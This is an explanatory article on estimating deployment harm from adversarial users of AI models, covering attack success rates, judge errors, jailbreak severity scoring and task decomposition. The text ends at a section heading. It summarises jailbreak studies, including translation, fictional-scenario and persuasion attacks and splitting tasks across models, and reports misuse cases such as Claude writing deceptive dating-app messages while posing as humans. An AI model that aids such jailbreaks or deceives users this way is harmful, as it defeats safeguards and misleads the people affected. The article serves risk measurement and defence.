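# Estimating the harm from a deployed AI model when a small share of its users are adversarial

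## What a deployment risk forecast has to estimate

When a company releases an AI model, most people use it for ordinary purposes, but a few try to get prohibited help from it, such as working malware or a plan for an attack. A deployment risk forecast estimates how often those few will succeed over some period and how much harm will follow. Developers need a forecast before release, when they decide whether the model's protections are good enough, and again afterwards, when they can compare it with what happened. Before release, the evidence comes mostly from tests, which include far fewer requests than the deployed model will receive.

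According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. ChatGPT alone was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to company figures in Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts*, and its audience has grown considerably since. With so few test queries by comparison, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a model gives dangerous help on one harmful request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 such requests will miss the problem about nine times in ten.

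A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest version of the calculation. If a service receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, it produces one harmful output a day on average, though about 37% of days would pass without one. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every query as equally likely to produce a harmful output. On a real service, nearly all the queries are about recipes, homework and code, and the danger comes from a small group of people who are looking for harmful outputs and will try more than once.

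### Safeguards, jailbreaks and attack success rate

Developers combine several kinds of protections, called safeguards. One is refusal training, which changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, while still answering factual and historical questions about it. Another is classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Classifiers sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

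Account bans work more slowly than refusal training and classifiers. At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the company may then close the account along with any others the same person holds. Refusal training and classifiers lower the chance that any one attempt works, while a ban only reduces the number of attempts a person gets. A forecast therefore has to estimate the two separately.

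A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic describes minor jailbreaks, which get past the classifiers only for requests that were very unlikely to be harmful anyway; narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, the chance that a jailbreak succeeds is never zero, and the forecaster has to estimate it.

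The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of tested harmful requests on which a human or automated judge scores the attack a success. It depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows, so careful reports use ASR@N for the rate with N attempts per request. Angell and colleagues gave five small open-weight models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and had an automated judge mark the answers. With one answer per request, the share of requests that drew a harmful response ranged from 0.3% for the safest model to 16.6% for the least safe. With 10,000 answers per request, it ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 74%.

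Those models are far weaker than today's leading commercial systems, and the researchers tested them without the classifiers and bans that commercial services use, so a forecast for a commercial service should not reuse the percentages. For any model, an ASR@10,000 of 74% means that 74% of the requests yielded at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. The chance of success on each try could still be very low. A forecast needs the success rate for the requests that real adversarial users make and the number of times they try.

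### Traffic as a mixture

The natural way to describe such a service is as a mixture of two populations. Let ε, the adversarial share, be the fraction of accounts that are trying to obtain a prohibited result. Then

accounts = (1 − ε) benign + ε adversarial

and the model's behaviour toward each population is a separate quantity. Developers' own reporting already leans this way: Anthropic, summarising its tests of Claude Opus 5, gives the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests separately from the rate at which the model wrongly refuses benign ones. Neither rate contains any information about ε. They describe what happens once a request of a given kind arrives, and how many of each kind will arrive is another matter.

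With the populations separated, the basic forecast is a product of four factors:

expected harm = accounts × ε × chance that an adversarial account succeeds × harm per success

An invented example makes the product concrete. None of its inputs describes a real service.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Monthly accounts | 100 million |
| Adversarial share, ε | 1 in 100,000 |
| Adversarial accounts | 1,000 |
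| Attempts per adversarial account per month | 50 |
| Mean success per attempt | 0.1% |
| Harmful responses per month | 50 |

A thousand adversarial accounts making 50 attempts each produce 50,000 attempts in a month, and a 0.1% success rate yields 50 harmful responses. Each account has about a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once. This is slightly less than the 5% from multiplying 50 by 0.1%, because a few accounts will succeed more than once, so the 50 responses reach about 49 accounts. The table omits the last factor, harm per success, because it is the hardest to estimate and the count of 50 is useful without it.

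Suppose the developer ignored the mixture and tracked a single failure rate over all traffic. If the average account sends 100 requests a month, the service handles 10 billion, and the 50 harmful responses amount to one in 200 million requests. A random sample would need about a billion requests to catch even a handful of them. Say that an automated judge also marks as harmful the responses to one benign request in a million, perhaps because the model answered a novelist's question too fully or because the judge was wrong. That adds 10,000 marked responses a month. If the number of adversarial accounts then rose tenfold, the harmful responses the developer cares about would rise from 50 to 500, but the total would rise only from 10,050 to 10,500, increasing the overall failure rate by less than 5%.

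Averaging over all traffic hides the adversarial users. The opposite mistake is to use the success rate from a test of only harmful requests for all traffic, which treats every user as adversarial. In the example, this gives 0.1% of 10 billion requests, or 10 million harmful responses a month, which is 200,000 times the correct figure.

### What is measured, what is inferred and what is guessed

Some of the four factors have better evidence than others. Because the forecast multiplies them, it can be no more reliable than the least reliable factor. A tenfold error in any one factor causes a tenfold error in the forecast.

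Developers measure the number of accounts directly. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026 (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). One person can have several accounts, which matters more among adversarial users because someone who expects a ban has a reason to keep extras. Still, errors in the user count won't make a forecast wrong by a factor of ten.

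The chance of success is also measured, but in tests rather than in real use. Testers choose the harmful requests, the number of attempts allowed, and the threshold at which an answer counts as harmful. Angell and colleagues, for example, used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. The result is reliable for the test itself, but whether it holds for the thousand people in the example depends on how closely their requests, persistence and skill resemble the testers'.

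The adversarial share has to be inferred, because adversarial users do not identify themselves. Enforcement data is the closest thing to a public count, though a poor one. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, and overturned 42,000 of those bans out of 398,000 appeals. But the company bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions as well as for misuse, so the total includes many people who never asked for anything dangerous. It also leaves out every adversarial user the company failed to notice, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on ε. Case studies describe who these users are but not how many there are. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors, among others, but Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones rather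 than typical misuse.

Estimates of harm per success are mostly guesses for now, partly because two successes on the same test can differ in harm by orders of magnitude. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with each level several times more serious than the one below. An average harm per jailbreak would therefore depend almost entirely on how many of the rare severe ones it included.

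Harm also depends on what the attacker could have done without the model. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The episode would count as a success when calculating an attack success rate, but Anthropic's evidence, which comes from an interested party, suggests that the uplift, meaning the harm added compared with a world without the model, was close to zero.

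### The assumptions behind the figure of 50

The naive product takes several things for granted, and a usable forecast has to relax each of them.

The estimate assumes that ε, the adversarial share, is known. The example would yield 5 harmful responses a month if the true share were one in a million, and 500 if it were one in 10,000. The test results give no evidence about which is correct. Statisticians have long studied this problem. Peter Huber's contamination model describes data that mostly follow a known distribution, except for a small fraction that may follow any distribution.

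This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 0.1% chance of success, but some requests are far more likely to succeed than others. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, the safest model gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of requests when asked once. If every request had carried that 0.3% chance, practically all of them would have drawn at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, but about 82% drew none. (The comparison is rough, because the single answers used the model's most probable wording and the 10,000 used random sampling.) People differ in their chances too. Suppose that 999 of the thousand adversarial accounts have no chance of success and one has a universal jailbreak that works every time. The mean success rate is still 0.1% and the product is still 50 harmful responses, but all of them now go to one person instead of about 49. Whether that is worse depends on the harm.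 Fifty scam messages may do similar damage however many people hold them, but 50 consecutive answers about building a weapon would help one person much more than a single answer would help each of 49 people.

Whether attempts succeed independently affects how much the monthly count of harmful responses varies, but not its average of 50. If one attempt's success has no bearing on another's, the count would fall between about 36 and 64 in most months. If a working jailbreak circulates on a forum, however, many accounts succeed at once. A year with 600 harmful responses in one month and none in the other eleven also averages 50 a month, but a developer who planned for 64 at most would be badly unprepared for the month with 600.

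Finally, the product assumes that neither developers nor adversarial users change their behaviour. Developers change their safeguards, sometimes within weeks. After the Amazon finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Adversarial users drop methods that stop working, copy ones that work, and open new accounts after a ban, so both the 50 attempts and the 0.1% will change once the model is public. Test results collected before release cannot include those reactions. Jones and colleagues, whose method forecasts rare behaviours from small tests, limited their misuse experiments to adversaries who do not adapt, and they name adaptation as one reason real traffic may differ from the forecast.

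## Defining the incident and the attacker

The hypothetical service in the previous section produced 50 harmful responses a month. Before a developer can compare a number like this with a test result or a limit, it has to decide what counts as harmful and whether responses are the right thing to count. It could define an incident in at least four ways, ranging from an event on a screen to harm to a victim.

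| Incident | What has to happen | Invented monthly count |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-violating response | The model gives an answer that the developer's rules forbid | 50 |
| Useful harmful answer | The answer is correct and detailed enough to help | 20 |
| Completed harmful task | The user finishes something that works, such as running malware | 4 |
| Realised harm | Someone loses money, data, health or life | 1 |

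A headline of "50 incidents" and a headline of "one incident" could describe the same month.

Policy-violating responses are the easiest to count, because an automated judge can mark them in bulk, but the count depends on what the developer's policy prohibits. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known bugs. Work such as penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's systems with permission, falls in between. The same code is legitimate or criminal depending on who asked for it and under what authority, which an automated judge can't determine from the response alone.

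A policy-violating response may also be useless. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that most of the jailbreaks the company had found seemed to make the model less capable, sometimes substantially, though it had done only limited testing. An attack success rate that counts every failure to refuse will therefore overstate how often attackers get useful answers.

Useful answers from a model don't guarantee that an attacker completes the task. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, but every participant made critical errors. A finished product can also fail in the field. Anthropic found a group in Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, which the group then test-fired.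 The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

For most forecasts, the best compromise is probably to define an incident as a harmful answer that is useful to the attacker. Developers can measure this in tests if they have expert judges, and it is closer to harm than a rule violation is. Completed tasks and realised harm matter more, but they usually happen outside the service, where the developer sees little or nothing of them.

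### Queries, conversations, accounts and people

The number of incidents also depends on the unit. In April 2026, Anthropic uncovered a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, to at least 25,000 real people. That is one incident if the unit is the operator, at least 25,000 if it is the victim, and about 2.36 million if it is the message.

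Accounts are the usual unit for the adversarial share, ε, because developers can count and ban them, but they often don't correspond to individual users. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for its own models. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A small team in Russia that was building software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Whether that team adds one adversarial account to the total or nine depends on the definition, which the forecaster should choose in advance.

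Every factor in the forecast has to use the same unit, whether that is the account or the person. Suppose that the 1,000 adversarial accounts in the example belong to 200 people with five accounts each. The service still produces 50 harmful responses, which reach about 49 accounts belonging to about 44 people. Each person makes 250 attempts and has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 4.9% for each account. A forecaster who multiplied the 22% by 1,000 accounts would predict 221 successful adversaries, about five times the correct number.

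Conversations are a middle unit that shows more context than a single query, but they can still hide an attacker's full purpose. The Yemeni group split its work across sessions so that none of them revealed the whole purpose.

### One answer or weeks of help

A single good answer from the model is enough to cause some harms. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw, for example, is dangerous as soon as someone has it, and each further answer adds to the danger. For these harms, counting useful answers gives a roughly accurate measure.

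Biological weapons may be different, because Anthropic expects that making one would take months and that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of queries over weeks or months. The company made the same assumption in May 2025, when it first introduced its stronger safeguards. If so, the most worrying jailbreaks are universal ones that don't degrade the model's answers, because a jailbreak that worked only briefly or made the answers worse would leave the attacker stuck partway through.

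The assumption greatly changes the forecast. If a project needs 30 useful answers, getting them at the example's success rate of 0.1% per attempt would take 30,000 attempts on average, and an account making 50 attempts a month would need 50 years. Someone with a universal jailbreak that always works would need 30 attempts. So the example's 50 harmful responses, scattered over 49 accounts, would amount to no incidents, and the forecast would depend almost entirely on how often a good universal jailbreak is available. Anthropic has tried to estimate this.

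Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, and says it is "not in a position to have a confident view on this". It still thinks that someone with months to work would gain far more from repeated help. If it is wrong, it expects its classifiers to reduce the risk anyway because they also aim to block brief requests, though it would be less confident in them.

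In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that sustained help is likely to be the greater danger but objects that one interaction could be enough for some people. An attacker may have only one obstacle left, and a single answer might remove it. The logic seems right to me, but nobody has publicly established how many such attackers exist.

Real safety judgments already rely on this assumption. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run for eleven months on traffic from about 50,000 contractors who were rating its models. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. That reason holds only if the assumption does, but Anthropic also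 had direct evidence. An AI model screened every message the contractors had sent. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that could not be attributed to Anthropic's own teams or to deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The number of queries a project needs may also fall as models improve, so a threshold of "dozens of queries" that suits one model may be too high for its successor. One researcher whom Anthropic banned had exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weaker models over weeks of planning bird flu experiments. A customer of the reseller mentioned above got a complete grant application for research on smallpox-related viruses from the much stronger Opus 5 in about an hour. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed and Anthropic does not claim that either scientist meant harm.

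### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Counting useful answers treats a trivial one and a catastrophic one alike. The five-level scale that Anthropic has drafted for cybersecurity, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), grades the techniques that produce them. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
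- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to find it is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level, for example when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

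Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, to illustrate how a jailbreak's rating on the scale depends on what other tools can already do. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw when it became public in December 2021, and no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating high. If the same jailbreak gets a model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the rating drops to CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

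A forecast of "serious jailbreaks per year" therefore needs a date for its baseline. Without one, a reader might credit the developer's safeguards for a drop that occurred because rival models had caught up. The scale also rates a technique regardless of who uses it. A critical jailbreak used by one careful researcher and one shared by a thousand criminals may differ in discoverability, but the rating does not count the people using either. The rating can help weight incidents, but it can't replace a count of them.

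### Harm built from permitted answers

Each kind of incident described so far begins with a response that breaks the rules, but some misuse involves no such response. In what researchers call task decomposition, an attacker divides a harmful project into parts, asks the model for the parts that look harmless, and does the rest some other way. A jailbreak test doesn't detect this misuse because no safeguard fails on any single request.

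Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, measured how well an attacker can carry out a harmful task by splitting it between two models. The attacker used a frontier model, among the most capable of its day, for the parts that were difficult but harmless, because it refused harmful requests. The easy but harmful parts went to a weaker open model, which usually complied with harmful requests but often lacked the skill to fulfill them alone.

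In one experiment the goal was a program that did a specified job while containing a specified security flaw. There were 300 such tasks, and GPT-4 judged whether each program met both conditions. The researchers also tested each model alone, both with a single prompt and with the task split into parts, to separate the effect of combining models from the effect of splitting the task. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest frontier model in the study, scored zero both ways. The weak models did as follows:

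| Weak model | Alone, single prompt | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Splitting the task did little for weak models working alone, and made two of them worse. Adding the second model helped more, though the gain varied widely. Llama 2 70B went from almost never succeeding to succeeding on more than four tasks in ten, while Mixtral gained only six percentage points over its best solo result. In a separate test on 130 hacking scripts, where the weak model itself decided how to split the task, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Claude 3 Opus.

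These models are several generations old, AI wrote the tasks, and GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of working code, so the percentages should not go into a forecast today. The researchers also made little effort to jailbreak the frontier models, and jailbreaking might have worked better on some tasks. The exact figures don't affect the finding that matters for counting incidents, which is that Claude 3 Opus could have an attack success rate of zero and still contribute to dozens of completed harmful tasks.

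Real attackers already work this way. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists that sent requests to Claude and routed the ones Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. It also banned a Russian buyer who used Claude to obtain goods for defence customers despite European export controls. The buyer's price requests, tender documents and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane". Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to get substantial help with biological weapons from harmless-looking questions, because it designed its classifiers to limit the tactic. Even if that is correct, a forecast for any other domain that is based on jailbreak rates needs a separate estimate of the harm from permitted answers, and the evidence for that estimate has to come from investigating whole accounts.

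### Who the attacker is, and whether they would use AI

Many adversarial users will never hurt anybody. Some are hobbyists who try to jailbreak models out of curiosity, and others do it for money. Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, has averaged more than 100 active participants a month. The company can leave these participants out of its count because they use designated accounts, but it has no such way to recognise hobbyists. A forecast of policy-violating responses should include hobbyists, but a forecast of realised harm should mostly leave them out.

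An attacker's skill matters as much as their intent, because an answer that lets a novice succeed may be worthless to an expert. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic worries about individuals and small groups with limited resources. For new ones, it worries about better-funded teams with expert support. Jones and colleagues note of their own experiments that "misusing" a model means nothing if the attacker could produce the harmful output unaided. The forecaster therefore has to specify what the attacker can't do alone, which is also the starting point for any later calculation of uplift.

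An attacker who could benefit from a model may still prefer a search engine, a hired specialist or a different model. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) give three criteria for judging whether attackers would use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose: plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility is whether the system can do the task at all, and one success by a team of testers is enough to establish it. Performance is how well the system does the task, including how reliably, at what cost, and how much better than the alternatives. Observed use is whether people actually use the system for that purpose.

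Most jailbreak results establish plausibility and cover part of performance. But a success rate doesn't show how the model compares with the alternatives, which bears on whether attackers would choose it. The dating-app studio, for example, used Claude for long conversations, a smaller model from another company to suggest short replies, and paid human workers for live video calls, which Claude could not handle. If attackers generally choose tools this way, the adversarial share depends partly on how useful the model is, and a developer can't safely assume that the share measured for an old model will hold for a much better one.

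Goldstein and Sastry point out that evidence of observed use is biased, because people hide malicious behaviour and the known cases are only those that investigators found. In September 2026 Anthropic reported conventional weapons development as a new category of misuse. Such projects may have been new to its service, or the company may have become better at finding them.

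## Measuring how often a single attempt succeeds

In the invented example, each adversarial attempt had a 0.1% chance of success. A real developer has to get that figure from tests, but the ASR that testers usually publish is the share of requests with at least one success. The per-attempt rate is the share of all responses that are harmful. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests ten times each, and 20 of the 1,000 responses are harmful. The per-attempt rate is 2%. ASR@10 is 20% if the harmful responses came from 20 different requests, but 2% if they all came from the same two. A forecast needs both the per-attempt rate and how it varies across requests, so testers should keep the result of every attempt.

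Both figures describe a set of test requests under one judge, one limit on attempts and one group of model settings, and changing any of those conditions can change the result a great deal. Neither figure is a fraction of real traffic.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The first attack drew 392 responses to each request and sent the most promising one to the judge, while the second drew only one. If a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 attempts will succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The researchers also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each, and got an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

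### The same attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (October 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the responses in three ways. A keyword check counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gave each response a risk score. The AI model Qwen3-30B followed a written rubric that gives refusals zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are.

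| Attack | Keyword check | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most effective attack according to the first two judges and the least effective according to the third. The keyword check was clearly wrong about many of these responses. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, which avoids every refusal phrase but gives the user no help. But the rubric was not always the strictest judge. For the fictional scenarios, it counted 56 successes out of 150, while the classifier counted none.

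The number and arrangement of attempts mattered too. On the model Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% under the rubric, against 32% for fictional scenarios. But the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses per request, in five separate searches, while the fictional-scenario attack was allowed one response. When the researchers allowed each attack five responses and limited rewriting to one search, fictional scenarios scored 66% and rewriting 16%. Because the number of searches also changed, the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone.

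The models were small and two of them were years old, so the percentages can't be used to estimate rates for a current commercial service. The researchers ran the full experiment once and had no independent human labels, so they could show that the judges disagreed but not how often each was wrong. Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the answers to them, which may have favoured that attack.

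### How judge errors add up

A judge can miss real successes or report false ones. If its sensitivity is the share of real successes it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless responses it flags, then

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

When successes are rare, the second term dominates. With the example's true rate of 0.1% and a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, the measured rate is about 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate. A forecaster who used it would predict 545 harmful responses a month instead of 50. Anyone who knows the two error rates can calculate the true rate from the measured one, but here a small error in the false positive rate would cause a large error in the result. Having people read the flagged responses is safer, and 545 is a manageable number.

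False positives do even more damage to an ASR, because one is enough to count the whole request as a success. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K responses is

1 − (1 − f)^K

With f = 1% and K = 100, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have an ASR@100 of about 63%. Keeping the figure below 5% would require a false positive rate of about one in 2,000. In practice a judge's errors tend to cluster on certain requests, which lowers the figure, but an attack that uses the judge's scores to choose its next prompt may favor prompts that trigger those errors.

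*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the human labels that Nguyen and colleagues lacked. It compares labels for 6,642 responses, from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, with the verdicts of four widely used AI judges. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR, which works by drawing many responses, had the lowest ASR after correction for false positives. On some requests, the judges were wrong even when they were nearly unanimous.

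The "coin flip" in the title overstates the problem for ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another AI judge had already flagged. This excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The phrase still fairly describes the cases that determine an ASR. The human labellers also counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would have failed. Their labels therefore match the previous section's "policy-violating response" rather than the "useful harmful answer" that a forecast should preferably count.

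### Results for recent commercial models

Requiring a majority of several judges to agree removes some false positives. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. One AI model flagged apparent successes, and five others from different companies then voted on each. The table pools results from the two attacks that Franco ran on all three models.

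| Votes required | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 4 of 5 (the headline figure) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The voting rule alone changes the rate for Opus 4.8 by a factor of more than seven. It also determines whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 looks weaker, although Fable 5 does best under every rule. The panel never saw successes that the first model missed, so even these rates may be too low. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and considers the evidence that Fable 5.1 declined stronger than the evidence for how much.

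One of the two attacks in this table tries many prompts and revises them in response to the model's replies, but the whole series counts as a single attempt. The other rewords the request persuasively once, so its success rates are closer to the single-attempt rate needed for a forecast: 3.00% for Opus 4.8, 0.42% for Fable 5 and 7.63% for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports much more reassuring results. The company 10a Labs sent the model more than 6,700 prompts about cyberattacks and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 whose answers could help either attackers or defenders. The attacker got useful information on two of the 200, both from the second group, but Anthropic does not say how many attempts were made per question or who or what judged the answers.

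Much of the gap between these results and Franco's probably comes from the subject matter. Anthropic's testers concentrated on cybersecurity, where its classifiers are strict. In Franco's cybersecurity category, 1.17% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 13.52% for fraud and other economic crime. If the 6,700 failed attempts were independent and typical of real attackers, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 2,200 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 22 successes a month in the invented example.

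A third contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, it produced a working exploit by combining the model's answers to harmless-looking requests with work from a weaker model. Anthropic's policy permits most of those answers individually, and the company expects that weaker models could do the same without help. A forecaster would record zero successes when counting jailbreaks but four when counting completed tasks, and would then have to ask how much Fable 5.1 contributed to those four.

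Anthropic's own automated test avoids the problem of judging text. An attacking model gets 400 calls to the protected model, and a program checks whether the attacker has achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, inside a sealed test environment. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5. This check works for cyberattacks, but nobody can safely run the equivalent for a biological weapon.

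OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement does not identify who or what judged the responses, or give the number of attempts. Some of the responses to the remaining 8.5% of requests may be useless.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 said they had found one in every system tested, but that the time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The research organisation FAR.AI measures cost instead. *Introducing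 the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not jailbroken.

Hours and dollars measure the effort needed to find a technique, after which nearly every attempt may succeed, so they can't replace the 0.1% in the example. For harms that require weeks of help, that effort is probably the more useful measurement.

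### How tests differ from deployment

Real attackers send a different mix of requests than a benchmark does, and this can greatly change the average success rate. Franco's category rates for Fable 5.1 would average about 11% if 80% of real attempts concerned economic crime and 20% concerned cybersecurity, but 3.6% if those proportions were reversed.

Some test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely cited set included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests on political activities. High success rates on such requests are weak evidence about a model's safety. OpenAI draws some of its test requests from real traffic, which helps, but it selects challenging ones, so the results should not be used as the success rate for the average adversarial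 request.

Tests also tend to leave out some safeguards. Anthropic ran the system card's general harmful-request tests without the additional protections it uses in production, and Franco did not model output filters or monitoring. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk, so a prompt that works from a new account may fail from one with a suspicious history. A test that uses only new accounts would then overstate the success rate for users with such a history, though its estimate may be about right for someone who opens a new account after every ban.

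Testers can be better equipped than any real attacker. OpenAI says that when AISI worked on its biological safeguards, AISI had unreleased prototypes, access to the monitoring models' reasoning, and permission to switch off some protections and enforcement. Few criminals will have any of these. But Franco's attacks ran without a human expert, and a contractor's 74 hours are few compared with the time that thousands of users can spend once a model is public. A developer therefore can't assume that its tests overestimate how often real attackers would succeed.

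### What to record

Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the definition of success, the limits on attempts and the evidence that the judge is accurate, along with results for unmodified requests given the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers should check the judge separately for each model and attack, because its error rates can differ between them. In their example, the true success rate is 50% on two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

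An adequate record for the invented service might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Success | A correct, detailed answer to a prohibited request |
| Requests | 400, in the proportions found in banned accounts |
| Attempts | 50 per request with no early stopping, or 20,000 responses |
| Attackers | Eight contractors without inside access |
| System | Release version, with classifiers on and account bans off |
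| Judge | An AI model flagged 218 responses, and experts confirmed 18 |
| Missed successes | The judge flagged 180 of 200 known harmful answers mixed into the test |
| Spread | The 18 confirmed successes came from seven requests |

The judge caught 90% of the known harmful answers, so the 18 confirmed successes imply about 20 real ones in 20,000 attempts, or 0.1%. If the developer had published only the judge's raw count, the rate would have appeared to be 1.1%, and ASR@50 alone would have given about 1.8% (seven of 400 requests). The correction for missed successes assumes that the 200 known answers resemble those real attacks produce. If they were more blatant, the judge's true sensitivity is below 90% and the success rate is above 0.1%.

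## From one attempt to many

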